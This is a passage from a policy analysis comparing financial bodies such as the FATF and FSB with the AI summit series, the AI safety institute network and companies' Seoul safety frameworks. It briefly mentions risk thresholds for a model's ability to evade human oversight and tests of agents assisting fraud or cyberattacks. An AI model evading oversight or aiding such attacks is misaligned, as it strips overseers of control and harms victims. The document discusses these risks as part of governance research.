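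The plenary makes all of the FSB's decisions. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) requires members to send senior officials: a central bank governor, the head of a regulator, a deputy finance minister, or in some cases their immediate deputies. The plenary approves the budget and work programme, appoints the chair and adopts every report and standard. It decides by consensus, without voting, a rule that dates from the original 2009 charter. A steering committee prepares its meetings, and standing committees handle particular subjects, such as weaknesses in the financial system or the implementation of standards.

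The FSB writes relatively few standards of its own. The Basel Committee writes them for banks, and other committees write them for insurers and securities markets. The FSB looks for gaps and overlaps in these committees' work, and drafts a standard itself when a problem falls outside all of their fields or spans several. It reports on its progress to G20 finance ministers, central bank governors and leaders.

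In the charter, members commit to implementing international financial standards, undergoing periodic peer reviews and taking part in monitoring. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes peer review as an obligation of membership. The reviewers' evidence includes public assessments of national financial systems by the IMF and the World Bank. Some reviews cover one country, and others compare how all members have handled one subject.

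The FSB is fairly cheap to run. It spent 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026 and had an average of 38 staff (FSB (2026)). The BIS paid 98% of the money, employs most of the staff, and provides offices and computers free of charge. This arrangement keeps the FSB small but leaves it dependent on the BIS, because it has no assets or income of its own. Their agreement runs to January 2028 and renews automatically for another five years unless one side gives at least a year's notice.

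The FSB cannot make law, inspect or fine a bank, lend money in a crisis, or order a member to do any of these things. Its charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", so a government that breaks a commitment faces criticism but no penalty. Members may leave at any time and may recuse themselves from any activity or decision that does not fit their own laws or policies. Because the plenary adopts reports by consensus, a country could in principle hold up a report about itself. The OECD's anti-bribery group avoids this problem by approving country assessments under a rule of "consensus minus one", so the country under assessment cannot block the verdict alone. The former sherpa recommends such a rule for AI.

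In 2025 the G20 itself asked how well the FSB works without these powers. South Africa, which held the presidency, asked the board to review its own work in encouraging and monitoring the reforms agreed since the financial crisis. The FSB's interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), attributes the request to concerns that commitment within member jurisdictions "may not be as strong as it once was". It reviews about 15 years of reforms, including those for derivatives, crypto-assets and banks that are too big to fail. It found that members had not achieved full, timely and consistent implementation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025).

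Even Basel III, the capital and liquidity rules that the Basel Committee drew up in response to the crisis, remained incomplete. Several members worried that the delays and national differences had themselves become a source of risk. The record on newer subjects is no better. FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* reports that a separate FSB review that October found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how members had carried out the FSB's recommendations on crypto-assets and stablecoins.

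These findings carry some weight because they come from insiders, who had good reason to present the record kindly. Randal Quarles, the review's independent chair, had chaired the FSB himself, and the rest of his team sat on its plenary. But "incomplete" does not mean "ineffective", since most large economies did raise their capital requirements for banks after 2009, though nobody can say how much of that they would have done without an international standard. The review does suggest that peer review loses force as the crisis that produced it recedes.

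### What the AI summits founded

The AI summits have produced an ongoing scientific report and an ongoing network of testing institutes, but neither has everything a standing body needs.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the governments present backed a report on the state of the science, and the British hosts asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each named someone to a panel that advised the writers. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Britain's AI Security Institute has provided the secretariat. The reports assess the evidence on what advanced models can do, what risks they pose and how well the safeguards work, but recommend no policies.

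The report is closer to a commission than to an organisation. It needs no standard or compliance check, because governments are only expected to read it. It does need funding for the next edition, which no treaty or charter obliges anyone to provide. The UN's scientific panel could take over much of the work. Bengio, who leads the report, already co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

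The network of AI safety institutes came out of the Seoul summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. It began work in San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, did not join separately from the EU, while Kenya, which had not signed, joined. Since then the members have been Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which belongs to both the FATF and the FSB, is not a member.

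The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations in its founding mission statement, and testing has been their most practical joint work. Before the San Francisco meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise, in early 2025, covered how models behaved in ten languages. In a third, which the members published that July, the testers checked whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

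The members used these exercises to find out how to test, not to decide whether a model was safe to release. That is a sensible place to start, because AI institutes do not yet have an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can disagree about how much capital is enough and still measure it in roughly the same way.

The network changed its name in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government described the change as a renewed focus on measurement. The new name also omits the word "safety", which the United States and Britain had dropped from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

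AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. The guidance is for outside evaluators, such as private testing firms. It explains how to define what a test is for, choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and log and debug the results. Individual institutes published papers alongside it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems and not just the underlying models. Canada's institute wrote about how much evaluators should disclose, and argued for openness except where details could help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or get around a model's safeguards. The members plan to work on further practices next, particularly for agents.

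| What a body needs | FATF | FSB | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | G7 leaders, 1989 | G20 leaders, 2009, from a G7 forum of 1999 | Ten countries and the EU, 2024 |
| Members | 16 at first, now 40 | 25 jurisdictions and ten international bodies | Nine countries and the EU |
| Host | OECD, Paris | BIS, Basel | None; Britain coordinates |
| Staff | Three at first, later 71 | 38 on average | No joint staff announced |
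| Money per year | €12.9 million | CHF 15.2 million | No joint budget announced |
| Standard | 40 Recommendations | Mostly standards from other bodies | Guidance for evaluators |
| Compliance check | Mutual evaluations and public lists | Peer reviews and public reports | None |
| Main sources | FATF; AML Intelligence | FSB | AISI |

The lack of a joint budget matters less because the institutes have their own money. Britain started its institute with £100 million, several times what the FSB spends in a year. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. But this money belongs to the individual governments and funders. If Britain lost interest in coordinating the network, there would be no permanent office to carry on the work until another country took over.

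The lack of a standard for developers is more serious. The guidance covers how to measure a capability, but it sets no level at which a company should hold a model back, so members have made no commitments to one another that a peer review could check. By comparison, two years after its founding, the FATF had 40 Recommendations, and three governments had volunteered for evaluation. Its subject was easier because it could draw on laws that several members had already tried, and because money launderers' methods changed more slowly than AI models do. The network may need its measurements before it can write a useful standard, but its members have not announced that they intend to write one.

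### Officials with matching mandates

The difference between finance and AI may be partly due to who attends the meetings. The former sherpa argues in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee works because its members are officials with roughly the same mandate and responsibilities. AI has no equivalent, since only a few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones have no power to investigate or punish companies.

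The practical problem is applying a rule at home once members have agreed to it. A bank supervisor who agrees to a rule in Basel can usually start the procedure for applying it to banks. If an AI board met tomorrow, one country might send a digital minister, another someone from a standards agency and a third someone from its intelligence service. They could agree on a rule for releasing models, but most of them would have no authority to apply it.

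The objection is strongest for the Basel Committee and weaker for the two bodies in the cases above. The FSB's members include finance ministries, central banks and securities regulators, which have different powers and often different views, and countries divide the work among them in different ways. The FSB deals with this by giving many countries more than one seat. An AI board could likewise let a country send, for example, its testing institute and the ministry that can propose legislation. This would work only if someone in the delegation had, or could obtain, power over developers.

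The history of the FATF better supports the reply that governments can create the officials they lack. In 1989 many countries did not treat money laundering as a crime, so nobody there could have had the job of fighting it. The financial intelligence units that now do much of this work hardly existed. The FATF wrote its standard first, its members created the units afterwards, and every member now has one. But the process was slow. The FATF did not explicitly require such a unit until 2003, and its assessors were then still finding countries that made little use of the information the units collected.

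The new units also had a great advantage because banks already needed a licence and supervisors could already demand to see their books. Governments only had to add a duty to an existing relationship. Most countries do not license AI developers, and many have no frontier developer, so their officials could be given the right title and still have no company to regulate.

Governments have nevertheless been quick to create one set of officials with counterparts abroad, the staff of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023, and a year later ten members launched a network. The staff do similar work and can compare results, but most have no power to make developers cooperate. In a paper for the network on how evaluators should set priorities, the French institute listed access as scarce, along with time, computing power and expertise. The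 main exception is the EU, whose AI Office is part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

Governments do not need to build identical offices, either. The former sherpa suggests the OECD's anti-bribery convention as a model. Under its principle of "functional equivalence", countries may rely on different laws as long as the results are comparable. For AI, one country could act through a regulator and another through export controls or government contracts, provided that each could stop the release of a dangerous model. Fewer countries need such powers than in finance, because a few states, above all the United States and China, are home to most of the leading developers.

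The matching-mandates objection is therefore stronger against a board meant to apply rules now than against one that tests models or writes a standard for later use. Governments can create the missing officials, as they did for money laundering, but the G20 governments' endorsement of the Carolina Principles suggests that they do not currently want to.

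## What happens to the work between summits

Someone has to work on a promise made at a summit after the leaders go home. The FATF and the FSB have staff who record what members agreed and ask about it later. The international AI summits have no such staff. Each host government chooses the theme and the guests, then hands over to another government with its own interests.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) traces the strengths and weaknesses of the series to its changing hosts, each of which can shape the event around its own priorities. That freedom gives a host a reason to commit its leader's time, and the leader's attention helped win promises from companies. But the main subject changes with the host, records can get lost, and a new host may neglect earlier promises that don't interest it. Henry de Zoete, one of the paper's authors, led the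 British preparations for the first summit.

Even the summit's name changes from host to host. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Switzerland, the next host, chose "Geneva AI Summit", which an official told ThePrint fitted the country's neutrality.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration recognising those risks. On the second day a smaller group met at leaders' level to discuss safety testing. Four major developers agreed at the summit to let Britain's new institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms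 make voluntary safety commitments*. Access later improved, and the institute has since evaluated models such as Claude Mythos.

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit, in May 2024, and added innovation and inclusion to the existing goal of safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds, meaning agreed points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Examples included the ability to help someone make a biological weapon and the ability to evade human oversight. The ministers wanted the proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory.

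The French summit, in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. President Emmanuel Macron had widened the agenda to include the future of work, innovation and culture, and expected guests from more than 90 countries. About 60 governments signed the final statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Governments had still not agreed on any thresholds when 20 states raised the idea again at the UN in September 2026.

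One French initiative had better prospects because it came with money. Current AI, a foundation for AI projects in the public interest, started with $400 million in pledges and now has its own chief executive, so it does not depend on the next summit host's interest.

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South. It drew nearly 300,000 participants and ended with a declaration that stressed safety, inclusion and the leadership of developing countries, according to NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit*. More than 80 countries endorsed it, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration was easier to sign than the Paris statement partly because it asked for little beyond voluntary cooperation.

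In New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the next summit and that it would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Within six months the emphasis had shifted, although the host was the same. By August the theme was "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy and safe use. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' announcement, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), does not mention international law.

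### The companies' promises in Seoul

The safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul are the best test of whether a summit promise lasts, because they have named signatories and a deadline, and anyone can check whether a company has published the document it promised. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later.

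Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would assess and control severe risks from its models. The company had to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The companies agreed to release details of their thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields.

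The deadline had a clear effect, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, as the summit approached. But The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the summit that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. A month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories, including xAI's, which was only a draft.

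In the ten months after the deadline, only one company that had previously published nothing produced a framework. This was the chipmaker Nvidia, which brought the total to 12 by December 2025. METR still listed six companies without one: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

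Publishing a safety framework was also easier than writing a strong one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

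Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores are not surprising. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. Vague wording is the weakness that matters most for keeping promises. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make them, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has broken its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why.

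Anthropic, which had the highest score, made the most conspicuous change on 24 February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and presented some of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, less careful developers would take the lead. It also argued that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

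Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept much of this reasoning. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without them. They also welcome the new requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the extra reporting.

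The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds. The text does not name anyone to decide which reading is right, and the governments that collected the signatures have no procedure for asking a company to explain itself.

Outside reviewers could do part of that job. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies have an independent party check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to such reviews, and Anthropic's new policy provides for one a year. That annual review covers the main procedural commitments, though, so a reviewer could find that the company had met them all without judging whether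 the risk was acceptable.

The idea of a safety framework spread partly through the Seoul summit, but legislators have done more than later summits to sustain it, and laws in California and the EU have made frameworks enforceable. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the European Commission's AI Office a framework.

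### The Oxford proposal

Velasco and colleagues published their plan for a more permanent series in February 2025, a week before the French summit. They wanted leaders to meet once a year, with an interim meeting at which ministers and experts would review earlier promises, discuss new scientific findings and prepare the next summit.

The summit would have two tracks. The first would deal only with the most advanced AI, and its members would qualify by criteria such as technical capability or having major developers in their jurisdiction. The suggested members were the EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Leading companies would take part, possibly as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries and would cover uses of AI in the public interest. The host could set the second track's agenda, while a committee of first-track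 members would maintain a multi-year plan for the first.

The division is meant to settle a conflict that appeared between Bletchley and Paris. A small group can agree on something specific that countries outside it may not accept, while a large meeting has wider support but often produces a weaker text. Under the Oxford plan, a host could invite more participants without pushing advanced AI off the agenda. The drawback is that the plan would visibly separate countries that negotiate from those that mostly discuss, and it would be difficult to agree on who belongs in which group.

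A small team would stay on between summits to keep records and prepare meetings. The paper does not recommend a full secretariat immediately, because it would cost money, take long negotiations and reduce the freedom that makes hosting attractive. Its location would also matter. For example, China, which is not a member of the OECD, might not trust staff the OECD provided.

Hosts have since adopted some of the easier parts, though they may have done so for their own reasons. In New Delhi, governments named the next two hosts, Switzerland for 2027 and the United Arab Emirates for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The two countries are to work together on the Geneva summit. Switzerland will hold it back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunication agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global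 AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*.

| Oxford recommendation | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A summit every year | 12 months from Paris to New Delhi, 16 from New Delhi to Geneva | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead | Switzerland named 16 months ahead, the UAE about two years | Swissinfo |
| Past, present and next hosts plan together | Switzerland is working with the UAE | Swissinfo |
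| Regular contact with the UN | Geneva summit adjoins AI for Good | NDTV |
| Interim meeting to review promises | Open "Road to Geneva" consultations; no review announced | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |
| Separate track for advanced AI | Two themes announced, but no separate track | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |
| Small permanent team | None announced | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |

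The missing parts would let somebody ask a government what it had done about its last promise. The gaps between summits have also grown, from six months before Seoul to 16 months before Geneva, so leaders now take longer to return to unfinished tasks. The Swiss government hopes that partnerships and initiatives will last beyond the Geneva summit, but it has not said who would look after them.

*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes a central online record of discussions, decisions and planned actions. Switzerland could start one without a treaty or anyone's permission, and pass it to the United Arab Emirates in 2027. The record would stop promises such as the Seoul thresholds from being forgotten when the host changes, though it could not make governments act on them.

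### The Nuclear Security Summits

An earlier series of summits had no permanent secretariat either, but it followed up on promises much more closely. In 2009 President Barack Obama announced an effort to secure vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years. He wanted to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which they could use to make a bomb. Leaders or senior representatives of 47 countries met in Washington in April 2010, and the series continued in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

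The joint communiqués were cautious because every participant had to accept them. Governments made more useful promises separately. Each brought a national pledge, such as giving up its highly enriched uranium or ratifying a treaty, and reported on its progress at the next summit. From 2012, groups of governments also made joint pledges that diplomats called "gift baskets". A reluctant country could stay out of one but could not block it. In The Hague, for example, 35 of the 53 participating countries agreed to put the recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into practice at home and to accept periodic peer reviews.

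By the US government's count, participants made more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits and had carried out nearly three-quarters of them by 2016. Obama said governments had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of uranium and plutonium, enough for over 150 bombs. These figures come from the government that started the series, and American programmes to remove such material began before the summits. But the summit dates did seem to speed up the work. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last of it left in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit.

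The summits also helped revive a 2005 amendment to the main convention on protecting nuclear material. The amendment extended the convention to cover material that a country uses, stores or moves within its own borders. Two-thirds of the convention's members had to ratify it, and many were slow to do so. The United States itself ratified it only in 2015. The amendment came into force in May 2016, a few weeks after the last summit.

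Leaders had decided in advance that the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit would be the last, so they had time to arrange a handover. They adopted action plans for five institutions: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and the Global Partnership, a group that funds projects against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. About 40 governments also formed a contact group of senior officials that would meet annually. The plans described what the summit countries would support within each institution, but they could not bind the institutions, and most of the other members had not been at the summits.

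Work on nuclear security slowed after the summits ended. *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty* (2019), from Harvard's Belfer Center, found that high-level attention had faded and that existing institutions had not filled the gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that publishes an index of nuclear security, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012, 24 in 2016, 22 in 2018 and still 22 in 2023. It reported in 2020 that progress had slowed significantly, and in 2023 that security conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries.

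The end of the summits was only one cause of the slowdown. The countries most willing to give up their material had already done so, and relations between Russia and the West had collapsed. Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit, and the Global Initiative, which it co-led with the United States, suspended its meetings in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. So nobody can say how much faster the work would have gone if leaders had kept meeting. But the slowdown suggests that a good handover document cannot replace leaders' attention, even when the receiving institutions are well established.

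The work of the AI summits would be harder to hand over, because they have the network of testing institutes and the *International AI Safety Report* but nothing with the IAEA's staff or membership. Their promises are also harder to verify, since inspectors can weigh uranium and watch a shipment leave, but a developer can change a risk threshold by editing a document. The AI summits could easily copy the way the nuclear summits collected pledges, though. Each government could make its own promise in Geneva, such as passing a law that requires developers to report serious incidents, and account for it in the Emirates a year later. A smaller group could agree on risk thresholds without waiting for the rest.

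### Counting kept promises

University researchers do much of the regular checking on G7 and G20 commitments. The G7 Research Group in Toronto and its sister group for the G20 select some of the commitments in each communiqué and track what members do about them until the next summit. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment.

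The researchers average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that an average of 0 becomes 50%. If 12 of 20 members comply fully with a promise, six comply partly and two do nothing, the average is (12 − 2) ÷ 20, or +0.5, which converts to 75%. A group would score 50% if every member complied partly, or if half complied fully and the other half did nothing.

G20 members have averaged about 70% compliance since 2008, and G7 members have done somewhat better. In an older study of the measurable economic promises that G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989, the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels found that governments had achieved only about a third of what they had announced. Their study compared promises mainly with economic results, such as growth or inflation, which governments do not fully control. The Toronto groups mostly check whether a government took action,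 so a new programme can count as compliance before anyone knows whether it works.

Scores also depend on the period assessed. A law that takes four years to pass will look like work in progress for several summits, while a government can organise a conference and receive full marks within months. The groups score only a selection of commitments, so the average depends partly on which ones they choose. Their reports are still useful for comparing members on the same promise or finding which promises a government ignored.

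Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show whether summits change what governments do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Governments write their own promises and tend to promise what they already intend to do, so they comply at a high rate even without enforcement. Judging an agreement requires estimating how far it moved governments from what they would have done without it. The more an agreement requires governments to change, the more they gain by cheating, and the more enforcement it is likely to need.

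At Evian, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers to "further discuss" AI, a request that is easy to fulfil. The ministers could receive full marks for compliance for their August meeting without reducing any risk. A promise to stop the release of dangerous models would probably score much lower, but it would be worth more even if only some members kept it.

Compliance scores for the Seoul commitments depend heavily on whether one counts published safety frameworks or assesses their contents. On the Toronto scale, the promise to publish a framework would have scored 65% as of December 2025, with twelve companies receiving +1, IBM and Samsung 0, and the other six −1. Stelling and colleagues scored the contents of the 12 published frameworks and found a median of 18%.

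## When a leaders' forum competes with standing bodies

Leaders can help the standing bodies that work on the same issues, but they can also hinder them by doing a body's work themselves, leaving it out of a decision, stopping it from gaining new powers, or founding a rival.

A leaders' forum can neglect a standing body's work without competing with it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 leaders' texts from Evian did not mention the Hiroshima process, even though the OECD had relaunched its questionnaire three weeks before the summit. The OECD lost some useful publicity, but nobody tried to take over its task.

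### Four ways of competing

In parallel work, leaders leave a body in place and have someone else do the same job. The sign of this is two sets of documents on the same question from separate teams. For example, the AI summits have the *International AI Safety Report*, while the UN has a 40-member scientific panel, which presented its first report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, experts and officials at a policy dialogue that month thought the two reports identified many of the same risks. The duplication takes up scarce experts' time, but it makes a finding harder to dismiss when both teams reach it. The teams are not fully independent, though, because they share a leader, Yoshua Bengio.

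Leaders exclude a standing body when they decide something within its mandate without involving its staff or its members outside the forum. The body's absence from the summit is weak evidence of exclusion, since it may have helped to prepare the decision. Better evidence is that its staff or members first see the text when it is finished, as IMF members outside the G8 sometimes did.

Blocking is the hardest to recognise because it produces nothing. A final text that stresses existing mandates, voluntary cooperation or national sovereignty may be a sign of blocking, but harmless documents use the same phrases. Better evidence comes earlier in the process, when a government publicly opposes a new power or deletes it from a draft.

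A rival body has a founding agreement, its own members and a mandate that overlaps with an older body's. For example, 75 countries signed the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency in Bonn in January 2009. Germany and other founders thought the International Energy Agency (IEA) paid too little attention to renewables. Most countries also could not join the IEA, which admits only OECD members.

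### Contested multilateralism

Much of this behaviour is what Morse and Keohane (2014) call "contested multilateralism", in which governments use one international institution to challenge another. Their definition has three conditions. First, an institution with rules and a mission already exists. Second, a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity to another institution, which may be old or new. Third, the rules or practices of the second institution conflict with those of the first or significantly change them.

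Moving an issue to an existing forum is called "regime shifting", and founding a new forum is called "competitive regime creation". A coalition can do one and then the other, and its members may include companies, campaigners or international organisations as well as states.

Whether a dispute leads to competition depends on what the coalition could do elsewhere. If the coalition has no alternative, the old institution stays as it is. If it has a credible alternative and nobody can veto a change, the institution should adapt, so the coalition has no need to leave. Competition becomes possible only when the institution's defenders do not believe the threat to leave, or when they believe it but someone with a veto refuses to give way.

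The dispute over patents in the 1980s shows how this works. American companies wanted stronger protection for their patents in developing countries, and they first sought it through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Each country had one vote there, and developing countries wanted lower standards for themselves. The United States and other rich countries therefore took the subject to the world trade talks, where they had more to offer and to withhold. Developing countries expected to discuss mainly counterfeit goods, but the talks produced a broad agreement on intellectual property, adopted in 1994, which they had to accept to get the tariff cuts in the same package.

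Governments could also enforce the agreement through the new World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. WIPO's members soon instructed it to help countries comply with rules written elsewhere. WIPO later recovered some of its role in negotiating treaties, but largely because the trade talks had stalled.

The concept fits rivals well, and it also fits parallel work when the two sets of rules conflict. It fits exclusion and blocking less well, because Morse and Keohane leave out disputes inside a single institution, and a government can prevent a new body from being founded without using a second institution. They also intend the concept to describe cases, not to predict when competition will occur or who will win.

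### When competition improves a slow institution

Challenging an institution can improve it. Morse and Keohane's clearest example is the UN Security Council's list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaida, whose assets every state had to freeze. The Council added nearly 100 names in the weeks after 11 September 2001. People on the list could not appeal to an independent body, and every Council member had to agree before a name was removed. In 2002 Sweden tried to have three of its citizens removed and failed at first, but it succeeded after separate talks with the United States.

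Governments complained for years with little effect. Then Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, took his case to the European Union's courts. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European regulation that froze his assets. The court could stop the EU's 27 members from carrying out the sanctions, although it had no authority over the Security Council.

The Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests from people who wanted to come off the list. After another European ruling against the sanctions, the Council strengthened the office in June 2011. If the ombudsperson recommended removing a name, it now came off unless the whole sanctions committee agreed to keep it. By 2013, the procedure had led to the removal of 26 people, and only three requests had failed. The European court still thought the protection inadequate, and ruled for Kadi again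 in July 2013.

Danish diplomats had proposed an ombudsperson in 2005, when few people at the UN thought the Council would accept one. The idea succeeded once someone outside the Council could withhold cooperation that the Council needed. Competition may not improve an institution if the challenger lacks this kind of leverage or wants weaker rules.

Gehring and Faude (2014), in *A theory of emerging order within institutional complexes*, argue that competing regulatory institutions can adapt to one another over time and divide the work. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, find that competition has both positive and negative longer-term consequences for the rules under which institutions operate. A government that defends a new AI body as healthy competition should therefore be able to say which failing of the older institution the new body would correct.

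### Copenhagen, 2009

The UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009 is an example of exclusion inside a body open to all states. Nearly every country belongs to the UN climate convention, whose members decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. They had spent two years negotiating what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's first targets, which ran until 2012. When more than 100 leaders arrived for the final days, much of the text was still in dispute.

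On the night of 17 December the Danish hosts brought together fewer than 30 governments to draft a shorter text. The group included the largest emitters, but also countries such as the Maldives and Ethiopia. The next evening President Obama settled the main remaining disputes with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. No European leader took part. Obama announced the deal to reporters before most delegations had seen the text.

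The Copenhagen Accord, about three pages long, recognised the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C. Developed countries would submit emissions targets for 2020, and developing countries would list the actions they planned to take. Developed countries also promised close to $30 billion for 2010–12 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. The accord called for a new climate fund and for international consultations on what developing countries reported about their actions.

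In the closing session, the Danish prime minister gave the other delegations an hour to consider the accord. Several countries objected, including Tuvalu, Sudan, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba and Nicaragua. Tuvalu thought the accord was too weak to protect low-lying islands, while others mainly attacked the way a small group had written it. After arguing through the night, the conference "took note" of the accord, which acknowledged that it existed but did not make it a decision of the convention.

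Many governments acted on the accord anyway. By the end of January 2010, 55 countries that together produced 78% of the world's emissions from energy use had submitted targets or planned actions. About 140 countries eventually associated themselves with the accord. But only the full conference, not a group of leaders, could set up a fund under the convention or give reporting duties to all its members.

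A year after Copenhagen, the UN climate conference in Cancún adopted the Copenhagen Accord's 2°C goal, financial promises, fund and consultations. Mexico, the host, had spent much of the year consulting other delegations to rebuild their trust. Bolivia still objected, but the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared the text adopted and said that consensus did not give one country a veto.

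The leaders had done in about a day what their negotiators could not do in two years, partly because they could make concessions that officials could not, and partly because they dropped the hardest task, which was agreeing on each country's fair share of the total cuts. Instead, each country chose its own target. The UN Environment Programme calculated in 2010 that, even if governments kept all their pledges, emissions in 2020 would be about five billion tonnes too high for warming to be likely to stay below 2°C.

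The lack of consent mattered more for actions that required the convention's institutions than for those each country could take alone. The same would probably be true of AI. A few governments with major developers could agree on risk thresholds overnight and apply them at home. But to have the UN's scientific panel monitor those thresholds, they would have to ask the General Assembly, which created the panel. Still, the members of the climate convention might have agreed on even less in Cancún if leaders had not produced a draft first.

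### Washington's request to the G20

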